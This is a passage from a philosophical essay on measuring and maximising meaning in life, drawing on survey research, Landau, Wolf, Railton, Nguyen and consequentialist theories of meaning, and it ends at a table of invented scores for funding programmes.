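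Both studies compare different countries at one time, and countries differ in much besides income, so the results don't show that economic growth makes people's lives less meaningful. People in Lagos and Osaka may also understand the question differently. A devout person may take "purpose" to mean the purpose God has given her and readily agree that she has one, while a secular person may think it requires some great project of her own. Since respondents apply their own criteria, the averages could differ even if the lives were equally meaningful by any single standard. A supernaturalist might take the results at face value and say that religious people have found what others lack, and a subjectivist could agree that they have more meaning without sharing the supernaturalist's view of God.

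### Meaning from hatred and obedience

People can also get a sense of meaning from things that hardly anyone would want more of. Landau's *Can there be overly meaningful lives?* cites Womick and colleagues (2019), who found that authoritarian worldviews predict a sense of meaning, and Elnakouri and colleagues (2022), who found that collective hatred, directed at groups and institutions, can increase it. Hatred of particular individuals does not have this effect. Laura King and Joshua Hicks have suggested that harmful worldviews may be hard to change partly because they make life feel meaningful.

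Landau thinks we should expect this, because purpose, mattering and coherence are largely independent of value. Anxiety and single-mindedness can make a person more purposeful, whether she is campaigning for clean water or against her neighbours' religion. A person can matter to others by harming them. A fanatic's view of the world may even be more coherent than other people's, because accepting a leader's word gives him a simple picture in which everything fits, while thinking critically and listening to opponents tends to produce a complicated and uncertain one.

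The statements in the questionnaires support his claim. A man organising a massacre could agree with "I had a good sense of what I am trying to accomplish in life" as truthfully as a woman organising a vaccination campaign. The worthwhile question differs in that people who answer it are judging value, but they are using their own judgment, so the man organising the massacre may sincerely give himself a 10.

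This doesn't conflict with the experiments by Prinzing and colleagues, whose participants denied that wicked people had meaningful lives, because those participants were judging other people, while wicked people who take a survey are judging themselves. The findings also don't imply that most people with high scores are bigots. Steger and colleagues found that higher presence scores went with more optimism and self-esteem and less depression. But the findings do imply that a country's average could rise whether its people became kinder or more hateful, and that nobody could tell which from the average alone.

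### When stretching the scale reverses an average

Even someone who wants only to increase felt meaning faces a further problem, because which group has the higher average can depend on how the answers are scored. Suppose people in two towns rate their sense of meaning as low, middling or high, and scoring these answers 1, 2 and 3 puts Town A slightly ahead. Scoring them 1, 2 and 5 could put Town B ahead, and both scorings are equally valid because the answers only have an order.

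| Town | Low | Middling | High | Average with scores 1, 2, 3 | Average with scores 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| B | 30% | 35% | 35% | 2.05 | 2.75 |

This is again the difference between ordinal and cardinal scales, and here it could affect real policies. Some comparisons still look safe. For example, if 10 per cent of people in Town C were low, 50 per cent middling and 40 per cent high, Town C would rank above Town B on any scores that rise from low to high.

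In a paper about happiness, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) argued that even this isn't enough. Two people who answer "high" may feel very different amounts, and the survey doesn't record the difference. If the people who answer "high" in Town B feel far more than those in Town C, Town B could still have the higher average.

Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that the underlying feeling follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang showed that the assumption doesn't rescue the averages unless the curves are equally wide. Suppose group A has mean μ_A and variance σ_A², and group B has a lower mean μ_B but a larger variance σ_B². Replace each person's level x by e^(cx), where c is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The new averages are e^(cμ_A + c²σ_A²/2) and e^(cμ_B + c²σ_B²/2), and group B's is higher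 whenever

c > 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²).

With means of 0.2 and 0 and variances of 1 and 1.5, any c above 0.8 reverses the result. If group A has both the higher mean and the larger variance, stretching the bottom of the scale also reverses it. Bond and Lang applied the method to nine well-known topics in happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and unemployment, and found that the standard conclusions could be reversed.

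Other economists have replied that a reversal can be possible without being plausible. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued that many results would reverse only if people used the answer scale very unevenly, with the step from 9 to 10, say, standing for many times as much happiness as the step from 5 to 6. Michael Plant thinks people probably try to space their answers evenly, because that is the natural way to make themselves understood. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) found that people's ratings of their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods predict whether they leave them, and that the relationship is close to a straight line, which would be odd if the ratings were arbitrary. Another reply is to compare medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change which person is in the middle.

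The same problem applies to meaning, because it arises whenever answers are ordered, whatever they are about. In the Gallup poll, a country where 95 per cent of people say yes could have a lower average sense of meaning than one where 80 per cent do, if those who say yes in the second country feel it much more strongly. If everyone means roughly the same thing by a 4, the share of British adults who score 4 or less is a safer measure, because stretching the scale moves nobody across that line.

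The replies apply less well to meaning. Medians work for meaning as they do for happiness, but they are of limited use to someone who wants the largest total, because she could greatly improve the lives of the 30 per cent at the bottom of Town B without moving the median. The evidence from behaviour is about satisfaction, and people's sense of meaning may not predict what they leave in the same way. A nurse may stay in an exhausting job because it feels meaningful, or leave it for her health while thinking it the most meaningful thing she has ever done. Evenly spaced answers also wouldn't be enough if people apply different criteria, because their scores would then measure different things.

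Bond and Lang's argument is strongest against small differences between groups whose scores have different spreads, as in many comparisons of countries. It gives much less reason to doubt that someone who moves from 2 to 6 on the same questionnaire feels that her life has become more meaningful.

### What a score stands for under each theory

The questionnaires fit some *subjectivist* theories better than others, because subjectivists agree that meaning depends on a person's attitudes but disagree about which attitude matters. On Frankfurt's view, the depressed man who loves his children has meaning in his life even on a day when he would mark every presence statement "absolutely untrue". Calhoun's view fits better, because she thinks meaning depends on a person's judgment that she has good reason to value something, and people make nearly that judgment when they answer the worthwhile question.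 On Parmer's view, nothing is adding to the meaning of the master pianist's life, yet she might score 7 every year while the journeyman scores 5.

For a *hybrid theorist*, a score is evidence about half of what matters. Suppose that the nurses in a hospital and the salesmen in a fraudulent investment firm both average 6 for presence. Wolf could accept that both groups are strongly attracted to their work, but she would also want to know whether the work is worth doing, and she can't learn that from a questionnaire about their feelings. The score is uncertain evidence even of attraction, because a person can be devoted to a cause without feeling that her life is meaningful, as Semmelweis may have been at the end of his life.

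*Objectivists* can treat scores only as indirect evidence of meaning. Woodard suggests that people are more likely to find an activity meaningful when it is meaningful, which would give objectivists some reason to consult surveys. If thousands of people in very different circumstances found teaching more meaningful than telemarketing, that would be evidence that it is. Larger samples would also average out random mistakes, but not the mistakes that cults and authoritarian movements produce, because the obedience that raises members' scores also makes their lives worse.

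In such cases Landau thinks that more of one kind of meaning can lead to less of the other. In *Can there be overly meaningful lives?* he suggests that the SS soldier's life has less objective meaning if he finds his crimes meaningful than if he doesn't. He also imagines a woman who acts heroically against a tyrant and is punished with such long solitary confinement that she comes to experience her life as meaningless. If she filled in Steger's questionnaire in her cell, she would get a low score as a result of her heroism, even though it was the most meaningful thing she ever did.

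## Should a person try to have as much meaning as possible?

Even if someone could solve these measurement problems and see exactly how much meaning each option would add to her life, she would still have to decide what to give up for it. In *Can there be overly meaningful lives?*, Landau argues that a life can contain too much meaning, and that people should sometimes choose less than they could have.

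### Kierkegaard and his happier double

Søren Kierkegaard's books shaped both existentialism and religious thought, but his biographers describe a lonely and tormented man. Landau thinks his perfectionism, refusal to compromise and relentless honesty probably made him both a great philosopher and a miserable person. Emily Dickinson's sensitivity and unease with people seem to have led to both her isolation and her nearly 1,800 poems.

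Meaning can also conflict with a long life. Gandhi, Martin Luther King, Anwar Sadat and Yitzhak Rabin would all have lived longer if they had not done the things that made their lives so meaningful. It can conflict with autonomy, as when an army drafts a man against his will and he saves many lives in the war. Someone absorbed in a love affair may neglect her studies and stop helping other people. Landau says he has found no value that always adds to meaning.

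These conflicts don't yet show that anyone should turn meaning down, because meaning might be worth the cost every time. Landau therefore imagines that we could raise a child to become either Kierkegaard or Kierkegaard\*, an intelligent and cultured man whose life is much happier and somewhat less meaningful. He expects most people to choose Kierkegaard\*. Those who don't can shrink the difference in meaning and widen the difference in happiness until they change their minds. His argument is roughly this:

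1. More meaning sometimes comes at the cost of happiness, autonomy, health, love or other things worth having.
2. A small gain in meaning isn't worth every loss of these, however large.
3. People sometimes face choices in which the gain is too small for the loss.
4. So people should sometimes forgo a gain in meaning, or even accept a loss.

The example may exaggerate how much happiness matters, because parents feel responsible for a child's suffering in a way they don't for their own. But the second premise is modest enough that it still holds. Denying it would mean saying that Kierkegaard should have accepted any amount of torment for one more good paragraph. It also makes sense that people should sometimes reduce the meaning they already have. Landau describes a volunteer abroad who does much-needed work but is stressed and homesick. If she became more miserable while her work became less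 useful, she might be right to go home.

### Is the real target wider than meaning?

A maximiser can accept all of this and say that the choice of Kierkegaard\* shows only that meaning isn't the only thing that makes a life good, and that we should maximise how good a life is overall.

Landau's own account of meaning makes this reply hard to avoid. He holds that a life is meaningful when the value in its different spheres adds up to enough, and he counts happiness as one of those spheres. Suppose that Kierkegaard scores 10 for achievement and 1 for happiness, while Kierkegaard\* scores 8 and 7. If achievement and happiness count equally, Kierkegaard\*'s life is both better and more meaningful, by 15 to 11, so there is no conflict. A conflict arises only if happiness counts for less in meaning than in the parents' choice. Suppose it counts one tenth as much as achievement towards meaning,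 but half as much in the parents' choice. Kierkegaard's life is then more meaningful, by 10.1 to 8.7, but the parents prefer Kierkegaard\*'s, by 11.5 to 10.5. They are using a second measure of how good a life is, and the maximiser can say that this is the one to maximise.

The wider measure can also account for most of Landau's advice on choosing. He suggests accepting a small loss of one good for a large gain in another, and considering how likely the gain is. He also notes that people use thresholds, so someone very happy may readily give up some happiness, while someone on the verge of unhappiness may refuse to give up any. A maximiser can represent this by giving extra happiness more weight near the threshold than far above it. Landau adds that people far below the threshold may stop caring about happiness altogether. That may be true, but their indifference seems to reflect despair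 rather than the value of happiness, since a little relief presumably matters a great deal to someone so unhappy.

The reply is less informative when the competing value is morality. Landau also describes a man who is thinking of blowing the whistle on his superiors, which would endanger his job, relationships and poetry. If the wider good includes only what benefits him, maximising it could lead him to keep quiet when he ought to speak. If it includes everything anyone could have reason to care about, "maximise the good" means little more than "do what there is most reason to do", which doesn't help him decide. The reply therefore works only if the maximiser can say what the wider good contains and how much each part counts.

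### What people say they would trade

Economists have tried to estimate such weights by asking people to choose between options. In their 2012 working paper *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues listed 136 aspects of well-being drawn from philosophy, psychology and economics, 113 of which concern a person's own life. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2014.

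Respondents each considered 30 imaginary choices online, 11 of them about their own lives. The two options in each choice differed in two, three, four or six aspects over the next four years. For example, one might offer much better health and the other a slightly stronger sense that life is meaningful. Respondents said which option they preferred and how strongly. Because a computer picked the aspects and the size of the differences at random, the researchers could estimate a separate weight for each aspect. Their main analysis covers 4,608 American adults and excludes people who finished in under eight minutes.

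A weight of 0.32 means switching an aspect from "much higher" in one option to "much higher" in the other shifted the average answer by 32 per cent of the preference scale. The ranks below are among the 108 aspects that the researchers used both for personal choices and, reworded, for votes on national policy.

| Aspect | Weight | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 | 1 |
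| Your health | 0.42 | 3 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 | 4 |
| Your sense that your life is meaningful and has value | 0.32 | 10 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 | 11 |
| Feeling that the things you do are worthwhile | 0.28 | 20 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 | 39 |
| Your sense of purpose | 0.25 | 47 |
| Having a beautiful life story | 0.07 | 105 |

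On these figures, people would on average slightly prefer much better health to much more sense of meaning. They would be almost indifferent between *much* more meaning and *slightly* better health, because "slightly" had three quarters of the effect of "much". This may be partly because respondents paid more attention to which option was ahead than to how far ahead it was, so the survey is a better guide to how aspects compare than to how much of one is worth a given amount of another.

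The results fit Landau's view that people value meaning highly without putting it above everything else. But the averages hide some large differences between groups. A sense of meaning ranked 5th among men and 29th among women, and 7th among people with higher incomes and 24th among those with lower ones. The weights are also for felt meaning, which people can get from a cult. And they apply only to modest changes from people's present lives, so they can't be used to decide whether to live a radically different life, such as Kierkegaard's.

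The choices were hypothetical, and some answers look idealised. Respondents gave slightly negative weights to social status and power over other people. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that these answers reflect what people wish they wanted. If so, they would be less reliable for predicting behaviour, but they may be more useful to someone asking what is worth wanting.

The researchers also propose a test for double counting. A small increase in two aspects together should be worth as much as the sum of the separate increases if the aspects are separate goods, and less if they overlap. The same test could show whether the teacher choosing between two schools values meaning as something beyond achievement or is using both words for the same thing.

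### Could someone be a saint about meaning?

In "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf argues that a person can be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral. She describes a moral saint, whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are like this. Someone who devotes all her time to feeding the hungry and healing the sick has none left for reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving her backhand. She would also find it hard to enjoy cynical jokes, which require a less hopeful view of people than a saint can allow herself.

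Someone who tried to have as much meaning as possible would always choose the most meaningful option. Her life would be richer than the moral saint's, because playing the oboe can be meaningful. But she would have little use for gossip, silly films or an idle afternoon, except as rest that prepared her for something more meaningful. Wolf's essay helps to explain why this is unattractive. An Olympic swimmer also sacrifices a great deal, but only because her passion for swimming outweighs her other desires. The desire to be as moral as possible instead determines which other desires a person may keep. A desire for as much meaning as possible would do the same, so she would have to justify playing the oboe by how much meaning it added to the total.

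The maximiser can again answer that gossip and silly films belong in the wider good. Wolf responds that she doesn't think we can replace morality with a broader system that tells us how much of each value to pursue, and that at some point people have to judge without one. If she is right, the maximiser won't find the list of weights that maximising requires. But some balances can still be better than others, and a person can still recognise that the saint has gone too far.

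### Is enough meaning enough?

Instead of maximising, a person could look for a life that is meaningful enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this approach *satisficing* and recommended it because finding the best option takes time and information that people often don't have. A maximiser can agree, since she should also count the time and effort that searching takes.

Michael Slote makes the stronger claim that it can be rational to turn down something better even when you could have it without giving anything up. In one of his examples, a person who has had a good lunch declines a free afternoon snack that she would enjoy, because she is fine as she is. Slote sees this as moderation, not a mistake about her own interests.

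Philip Pettit objects to satisficing, which means aiming for enough rather than the most. He argues that if one option is better and requires no extra sacrifice, a person has a reason to choose it and no reason to choose the other. Suppose a retired composer could press a button that would let one of her songs comfort a stranger without burdening anyone. If she refused because her life was already meaningful enough, it would be hard to see what she gained. Ben Bradley points out that satisficing can even permit people to prevent something better. If 50 units of meaning are enough and the composer is on course for 60, satisficing allows her to spoil her own work until she has 50.

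Slote's snack example is more convincing than the button example because a real snack usually has some downside. The person may dislike fussing over small pleasures, or may not want to become someone who takes everything on offer. Once we count these downsides, a maximiser would decline the snack too. Slote's claim about improvements with no downside is therefore hard to accept, but most gains in meaning do have one, and people may already refuse those gains under Landau's argument.

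People can also go wrong by setting the standard for "enough" too high. In *Finding Meaning in an Imperfect World* (2017), Landau criticises *perfectionism*, the view that a life is meaningful only if it includes excellence or some rare and difficult achievement. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes the book as an attempt to free people from the belief that their lives are not meaningful enough. A perfectionist who falls short of her standard will conclude that her life is meaningless, and may overlook the friends and work that make it worthwhile.

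A person can try to have as much meaning as possible without being a perfectionist. A runner can try for her best possible time without thinking that her slower runs were worthless, and a maximiser can likewise regard an ordinary life as meaningful while trying to add to it. Landau's criticism applies more strongly to people who think a life that falls short of the maximum has no meaning.

The reviewer in The Philosophers' Magazine thinks Landau may make a meaningful life too easy to achieve. Landau allows simple pleasures, healthy food, friends and being alive to add meaning, and says that recognising their value adds more. The reviewer can't see how anyone would then fail to have a meaningful life. This is a problem for a satisficer, because a standard everyone already meets gives no guidance. It matters less to a maximiser, who can still ask which of two lives above the standard is more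 meaningful.

### Does trying for more backfire?

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick described what he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism, that people who aim too directly at pleasure get less of it. To enjoy a game, a player has to want to win, at least while it lasts. If she keeps checking how much fun she is having, she spoils her enjoyment. Sidgwick didn't think this refuted hedonism, because a sensible person who knows about the danger can become absorbed in other aims for a while.

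Meaning may be even harder to aim at. David Schmidtz's *Meanings of Life* connects this thought with Zen, and suggests that worrying about meaning may make life less meaningful. The strength of this effect depends on the theory of meaning. If a doctor cures malaria only to give her own life meaning, her patients still recover, so an objectivist can still credit her with nearly all of the meaning. On Wolf's hybrid view, a man who visits his sick brother only to gain meaning misses some of it, because he doesn't care about his brother in the right way.

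Psychologists have studied related forms of trying too hard. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Barry Schwartz and colleagues (2002) asked more than 1,700 people whether they tended to look for the best option, for example by changing television channels or watching for better jobs. People who scored high were on average less happy, less satisfied with life and more prone to regret. In a study of job hunting by Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz (2006), graduates who scored high found jobs with starting salaries about 20 per cent higher than other graduates', but felt worse about the jobs. If the same happened with meaning, people who tried to maximise it could end up with more meaningful lives but feel disappointed with them.

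The first result depends heavily on the questionnaire. Schwartz's scale includes difficulty in deciding and constant comparison of alternatives, which could make people unhappy even if high standards don't. When Dalia Diab and colleagues (2008) wrote a new scale that asked more directly about wanting the best, scores had no correlation with life satisfaction. The evidence is therefore stronger against endless searching than against having an ambitious goal.

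In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?*, Iris Mauss and colleagues (2011) gave some of the women in an experiment a made-up newspaper article about how important it is to be happy. After reading it, these women enjoyed a cheerful film clip less than the others did, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. But Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon (2013) found that people who tried to become happier while listening to upbeat music ended up in a better mood than people who listened without trying. This conflicts with an earlier experiment in which trying to be happy while listening to Stravinsky made people feel worse.

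Later research may explain why the findings conflict. Maike Luhmann and colleagues (2016) found that the questionnaire Mauss's team had used to measure how much people value happiness combines several attitudes that relate differently to well-being. In 2024 a team led by Felicia Zerwas, which included Mauss, reported that worrying about whether one is happy enough was linked to lower well-being, but treating happiness as an important goal was not.

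The research on meaning itself is mostly correlational. Searching for meaning is weakly and negatively correlated with having a sense of it, but this could be because people who lack something are more likely to look for it. More worryingly, Steger and colleagues (2008) reported that people who were searching also tended to brood more, and that searching didn't seem to lead to finding. However, Nansook Park and colleagues (2010) found that among people who already had a strong sense of meaning, those who kept searching were more satisfied with their lives. None of these studies measured objective meaning.

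### A standard need not be a rule for deciding

Even if aiming at meaning did reduce it, more meaning could still be better than less. Peter Railton's "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984) distinguishes the standard by which a person judges success from what they think about while acting. Railton describes a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. His coach tells him to think about the game and not about the score. Winning is still his standard of success, even though he plays better when he isn't thinking about it.

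Railton applies the same idea to love. In his example, John looks after his wife Anne devotedly, but when someone praises him, he explains that he can do a lot of good because he is especially well placed to know what she needs. Anne would understandably be hurt. Juan helps his wife Linda because he loves her. He also believes that the world is better when people love each other like this, and he would try to change if that stopped being true. Railton thinks Juan can meet a maximising standard without letting it distance him from Linda.

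Someone who wants to maximise meaning could live like Juan. She would visit her brother for his sake and practise the piano because she loves music, and would think about the amount of meaning in her life only now and then, perhaps when choosing a career or when something seemed to be going wrong. An account of meaning can therefore be correct without being much use from hour to hour, which makes it less of a problem that Wolf, in her lectures on meaning, admits she can offer only the most abstract advice about how to get a meaningful life.

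Juan would reconsider his love if the world were better off without it, and some people will feel that this is still too conditional. But most love has some conditions. A wife may love her husband for his own sake and still leave if he becomes violent. It would be more disturbing if Juan would leave whenever he could do slightly more good elsewhere, and Railton's defence depends on Juan not being like that. The maximiser likewise has to form attachments that she won't break for every small gain in meaning. She will sometimes miss a gain as a result, but she may have more meaning over her life than someone who keeps looking for gains.

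### When the score takes over

Railton's reply assumes that the maximiser can step back and judge her life by a standard she still understands. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how people can lose that ability. Value capture happens when a person whose values are rich, subtle or still developing enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate her reasoning, and she doesn't adjust it to her own circumstances.

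Nguyen describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. He guesses they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The Fitbits gave them a clear number, and nothing similar measured the rest of the holiday.

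Rankings of American law schools had a larger effect. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, whose research Nguyen uses, applicants once had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because some schools specialised in research and others in corporate work or social activism. After a magazine began to publish a single ranking, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them. Many schools gave up their distinctive missions, because pursuing them lowered their rank, and they then lost donations and applicants.

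Nguyen accepts some uses of numbers. Someone who wants to feel better in her body can count steps for a few months, then ask whether she feels better, and stop if she doesn't. He calls this the controlled use of a proxy. It is close to Railton's distinction, because her standard is still the richer idea of health, and she uses the step count only as a day-to-day guide.

But Nguyen thinks that many cases of capture begin like this. In what he calls *application capture*, a person still describes her values the same way and changes only how she applies them. A philosopher may sincerely say that he cares about truth and wisdom, yet judge each of his articles by how many citations it gets. If he asks whether his career is serving wisdom, he looks at the citations again, so his review relies on the same measure it was supposed to keep in check.

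Numbers are attractive partly because they are easy to understand, and people tend to trust what they can take in easily. Numbers also make choices easy to explain to others. Nguyen compares this appeal to the pleasure of games, in which players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing it. A woman who has wondered for years whether her life is meaningful may be relieved to learn that her score on a meaning scale rose from 5.2 to 5.6.

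Nguyen thinks she is worse off because she stops fitting her values to herself. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the usual scale of difficulty and was miserable. He realised from his boredom and dread that the goal was wrong for him, so he began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and he came home happy and rested. Institutions can't easily supply goals that fit so closely, because a measure that thousands of people must apply in the same way has to leave out whatever depends on personal circumstances. This is true even when the people involved choose the measure together. When Nguyen helped to defend the humanities at his university, his group chose to measure the number and diversity of staff because nobody could track creativity over many years.

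Nguyen's argument doesn't condemn maximising, since his complaint is that captured people end up with worse lives. It also relies on feelings, which can mislead. The cult member is engaged and full of purpose, so he would stay if he went by his feelings, while Semmelweis might have concluded that hand-washing was a poor fit for him. Adjusting goals to experience works best for choices like Nguyen's, where several activities are worthwhile and a person has to find out which suits her. To choose between good and bad causes, she also needs evidence about how they affect other people.

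Someone who scored her own weeks for purpose, coherence and mattering would risk capture, pursuing the score in place of meaning itself, even if she meant well. An afternoon reminiscing with an old friend does little for her sense that she is accomplishing something, so she might see him less often and her score would rise. She would have to think about the friendship itself, rather than the score, to judge whether her life had become more meaningful.

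In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring is so much fun in games and so harmful elsewhere. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Score*, his answer is that scores in games let players solve problems creatively, while institutional scores make policies rigid and distort people's values. Players can also put a game away when it is over. Nguyen opens the book with a score that was always present in his own life, the rankings of philosophy journals. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, nobody ever told him to care about the rankings, but everyone around him talked in terms of them, and he came to assume that success meant climbing the list. He grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left philosophy after ten years, but then he stopped following the rankings and began to write about whatever made him curious.

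## What follows for a theory that aims at meaningful lives, not just pleasant ones?

Nguyen could decide for himself to stop following the rankings, but a foundation or a government that wants other people to live meaningfully can't make that decision for them. The people who run it need a theory of what to aim at, and it has to cover many lives, including those of people who disagree about what makes life meaningful.

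### Meaning as doing good

The simplest candidates are *consequentialist* theories, on which a life is meaningful because of the good that comes of it. G. E. Moore thought that people who ask about the meaning of life may only want to know what use a life is. His answer, quoted in Metz (2003), *Utilitarianism and the Meaning of Life*, is that a life is of use if and only if the universe contains more intrinsic value than it would have without that person's actions and experiences. Bramble (2015), in *Consequentialism about Meaning in Life*, similarly argues that a whole life was meaningful if and only if the world was, or will be, better in some way because the person existed. Most people meet this condition, since nearly everyone makes somebody else better off at some point.

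On Aaron Smuts's *good cause account*, a life is meaningful to the extent that it promotes the good, even if the person didn't intend it and even if someone else would have done the same had that person never lived. Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The Meaning of Life, Equality and Eternity*, object that this is too generous. They imagine a snail that crawls into a terrorist's bomb, jams the mechanism and saves 100,000 people in a stadium. In their view, a life has meaning for the one who lives it only if that individual produces good intentionally, which a snail can't do.

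Stevenson (2024), in *Consequentialism, Welfarism, and Meaning in Life*, narrows the good to well-being. On his *welfarism about meaning*, a life gains meaning only by promoting or protecting the well-being of others. His doctoral thesis, *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*, adds that harming others takes meaning away, and that the balance of good over harm determines how meaningful a life is. The person's own well-being doesn't count. Bramble imagines a botanist shipwrecked on a desert island, alone with her equipment and overjoyed to be free to study the plants. He is tempted to say that her life has become far more meaningful. Stevenson thinks her studies add no meaning, because they benefit nobody else.

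Welfarism would suit a planner because it supplies a zero point and, if well-being comes in amounts, amounts of meaning too. But on this theory, the life of a mountaineer who loves her climbs has hardly any meaning, and that of a mathematician whose beautiful proofs nobody reads has none. Stevenson replies that such people have fulfilment or purpose, which we mistake for meaning. He may be right that people confuse these ideas, since "meaning" does seem to have several senses. But the same reply would protect almost any theory, and a rival theorist could say that Stevenson has given a good account of helpfulness and mistaken it for meaning.

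### Does it matter who does the good, and how?

Metz (2017), in *Neutrality, Partiality, and Meaning in Life*, argues that consequentialists leave out several things that matter, including being the person who does the good. A father wants to bring up his children with love himself, even if he knows that a stepfather would have done it equally well. By Moore's test his efforts might add nothing, since the children would have turned out the same. Metz thinks they still add meaning to his life, and Stevenson agrees. If you pull a drowning child out of a pond, the rescue is no less meaningful if your friend was about to do it.

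They seem right about who deserves the credit, but a planner still has to care about the comparison. Suppose two swimmers race to save the same child, and only one can be her rescuer. If being the rescuer adds meaning, each has a reason to get there first, while someone who wants more children to survive would send one of them to help a child in another pond.

Metz also denies that a person's own pleasure counts in the way that other people's does. He imagines a hungry mother and son, and some food that would benefit her slightly more than him. If everyone's well-being counted equally, she would add more meaning to her life by eating the food than by giving it to her son, which is hard to believe. Stevenson can accept Metz's point, and uses an earlier version of the example to explain why he leaves out the person's own well-being.

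Metz's remaining objection is that a maximally meaningful life takes effort. Robert Nozick described a results machine that produces any outcome at the press of a button. Metz accepts that someone ought to press it if the outcome is good enough, but denies that doing so could make anyone's life maximally meaningful. Smuts suggested that the presser is only a background condition, like the oxygen in a house fire, but Metz thinks the presser is more like the person who strikes the match. Bramble suspected that we are assuming somebody else would press the button if the presser didn't. Metz answers that his verdict stays the same even if the button responds only to the presser's fingerprint, because pressing it is still too easy.

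Wells (2015), in *Meaning in Consequences*, gives a more general defence. A consequentialist can say that hard work makes an outcome better, either because effort is good in itself or because good results are worth more when someone has worked for them. She can also say that the world is better when people appreciate the good they do, which would explain why a Mother Teresa who felt alienated from her work would have a less meaningful life than one who didn't. Metz replies with another machine, which prompts two other people to achieve something through their own hard work. If achievement is just one more good to produce, pressing its button should add more meaning to your life than achieving something yourself, and Metz doesn't believe it would.

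A consequentialist could go further and say that each person should rank outcomes by a standard that gives extra weight to her own achievements. Wells cites the philosopher Douglas Portmore, who argues that one can build a consequentialist copy of any plausible moral theory by including whatever matters in that theory in the ranking of outcomes. Wells infers that counterexamples will never settle the debate about meaning either. This saves consequentialism, but a copy gives the right verdicts only because someone has already worked them out, so it can't help a planner when nobody knows the verdict. Wells also quotes Elizabeth Anderson's more general complaint that consequentialist theories of reasons for action can recommend almost any aim but don't explain why that aim is worth having.

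### A circle of people helping each other

Stevenson doesn't commit to a theory of well-being, but his theory of meaning isn't compatible with all of them. If well-being includes meaning, then one way to help a person is to make her life more meaningful, and on a welfarist theory she gets that meaning by helping someone else. At some point in this chain, someone has to receive a benefit that doesn't itself come from helping others.

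A small model with invented numbers makes the difficulty clear. Two neighbours devote themselves to each other. Each has some welfare b that doesn't depend on meaning, such as health and enjoyment, and each has an amount of meaning m. Suppose that each gets meaning equal to half of everything good in the other's life, which is the other's b plus the other's m. Since they are in the same position,

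m = (b + m) / 2.

If b is 4, then m is 4, because half of (4 + 4) is 4. If b is 0, then m is 0. Starting the neighbours with 10 units of meaning each and no other welfare wouldn't help, because the amount would halve to 5, then to 2.5, and keep shrinking towards zero each time we recalculated it.

This result doesn't depend on the share being one half. If each gets a share k of the good in the other's life, where k is less than 1, then m = kb / (1 − k), which is zero whenever b is zero. If each gets the whole of it, the equation becomes m = b + m. When b is 4, no number satisfies it. When b is 0, every number does, so nothing determines how much meaning the neighbours have. Help can multiply a good that is already there but can't create good where there is none. A theory on which meaning comes from benefiting others therefore needs some other good to start from, and can't treat meaning as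 the only thing worth having. Stevenson's own theory meets this requirement because he treats what is good for a person as separate from how meaningful her life is.

The model also has an odd result when b is 4. If the neighbours look after each other, each life contains 4 units of ordinary welfare and 4 of meaning, but if each looks after herself equally well, it contains only the 4 units of welfare. Anyone who adds the two kinds of good together should therefore tell people to do each other's chores instead of their own, even though this leaves their ordinary welfare unchanged. Persson and Savulescu quote Wolf's admission that it may seem odd for two people's activities to gain meaning when they benefit each other but not when each tends to her own well-being. They conclude that promoting one's own good can give a life meaning too. That removes the oddity, but it also implies that the mother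 in Metz's example could gain meaning by eating the food. It seems better to keep Metz's verdict and be suspicious of adding welfare and meaning together, since the total can double just because people swap chores.

### When nobody needs help

Welfarism faces a different problem in a world where everyone has plenty and nothing one person does for another makes much difference. Nick Bostrom imagines such a world in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where machines do every useful task better than people can. In a 2017 article about life without work, John Danaher worried that automation would cut the connection between what people do and the good, the true and the beautiful, because machines would cure the diseases and make the discoveries. Rescue, breadwinning and being the first to discover something would largely disappear as sources of meaning. Friendship, love, games, traditions, the appreciation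 of art and understanding something for oneself could survive. Some ways of benefiting others would survive too. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a machine that sings better is no substitute. Frankfurt's theory would be the least affected, since people could still care about things, whereas under welfarism the only sources of meaning left would be benefits that depend on who provides them.

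None of this is a reason to leave problems unsolved. A doctor who spends her life treating malaria would lose a source of meaning if someone eradicated the disease, but hardly anyone thinks this counts against eradicating it. If treating patients gives her life meaning because their health matters, keeping them ill to preserve that meaning would make no sense.

### Four ways to aim at meaning

A planner has to decide how to weigh meaning against pleasure, whatever meaning turns out to be. Suppose a foundation can pay for one of three programmes in a village. Masterclasses would help a gifted violinist play better. A workshop would let a lonely retired joiner teach apprentices. New heating would make both more comfortable. In the invented scores below, only the heating affects pleasure.

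| Programme | Violinist's meaning | Joiner's meaning | Total meaning | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Masterclasses | 12 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Workshop | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Heating | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |

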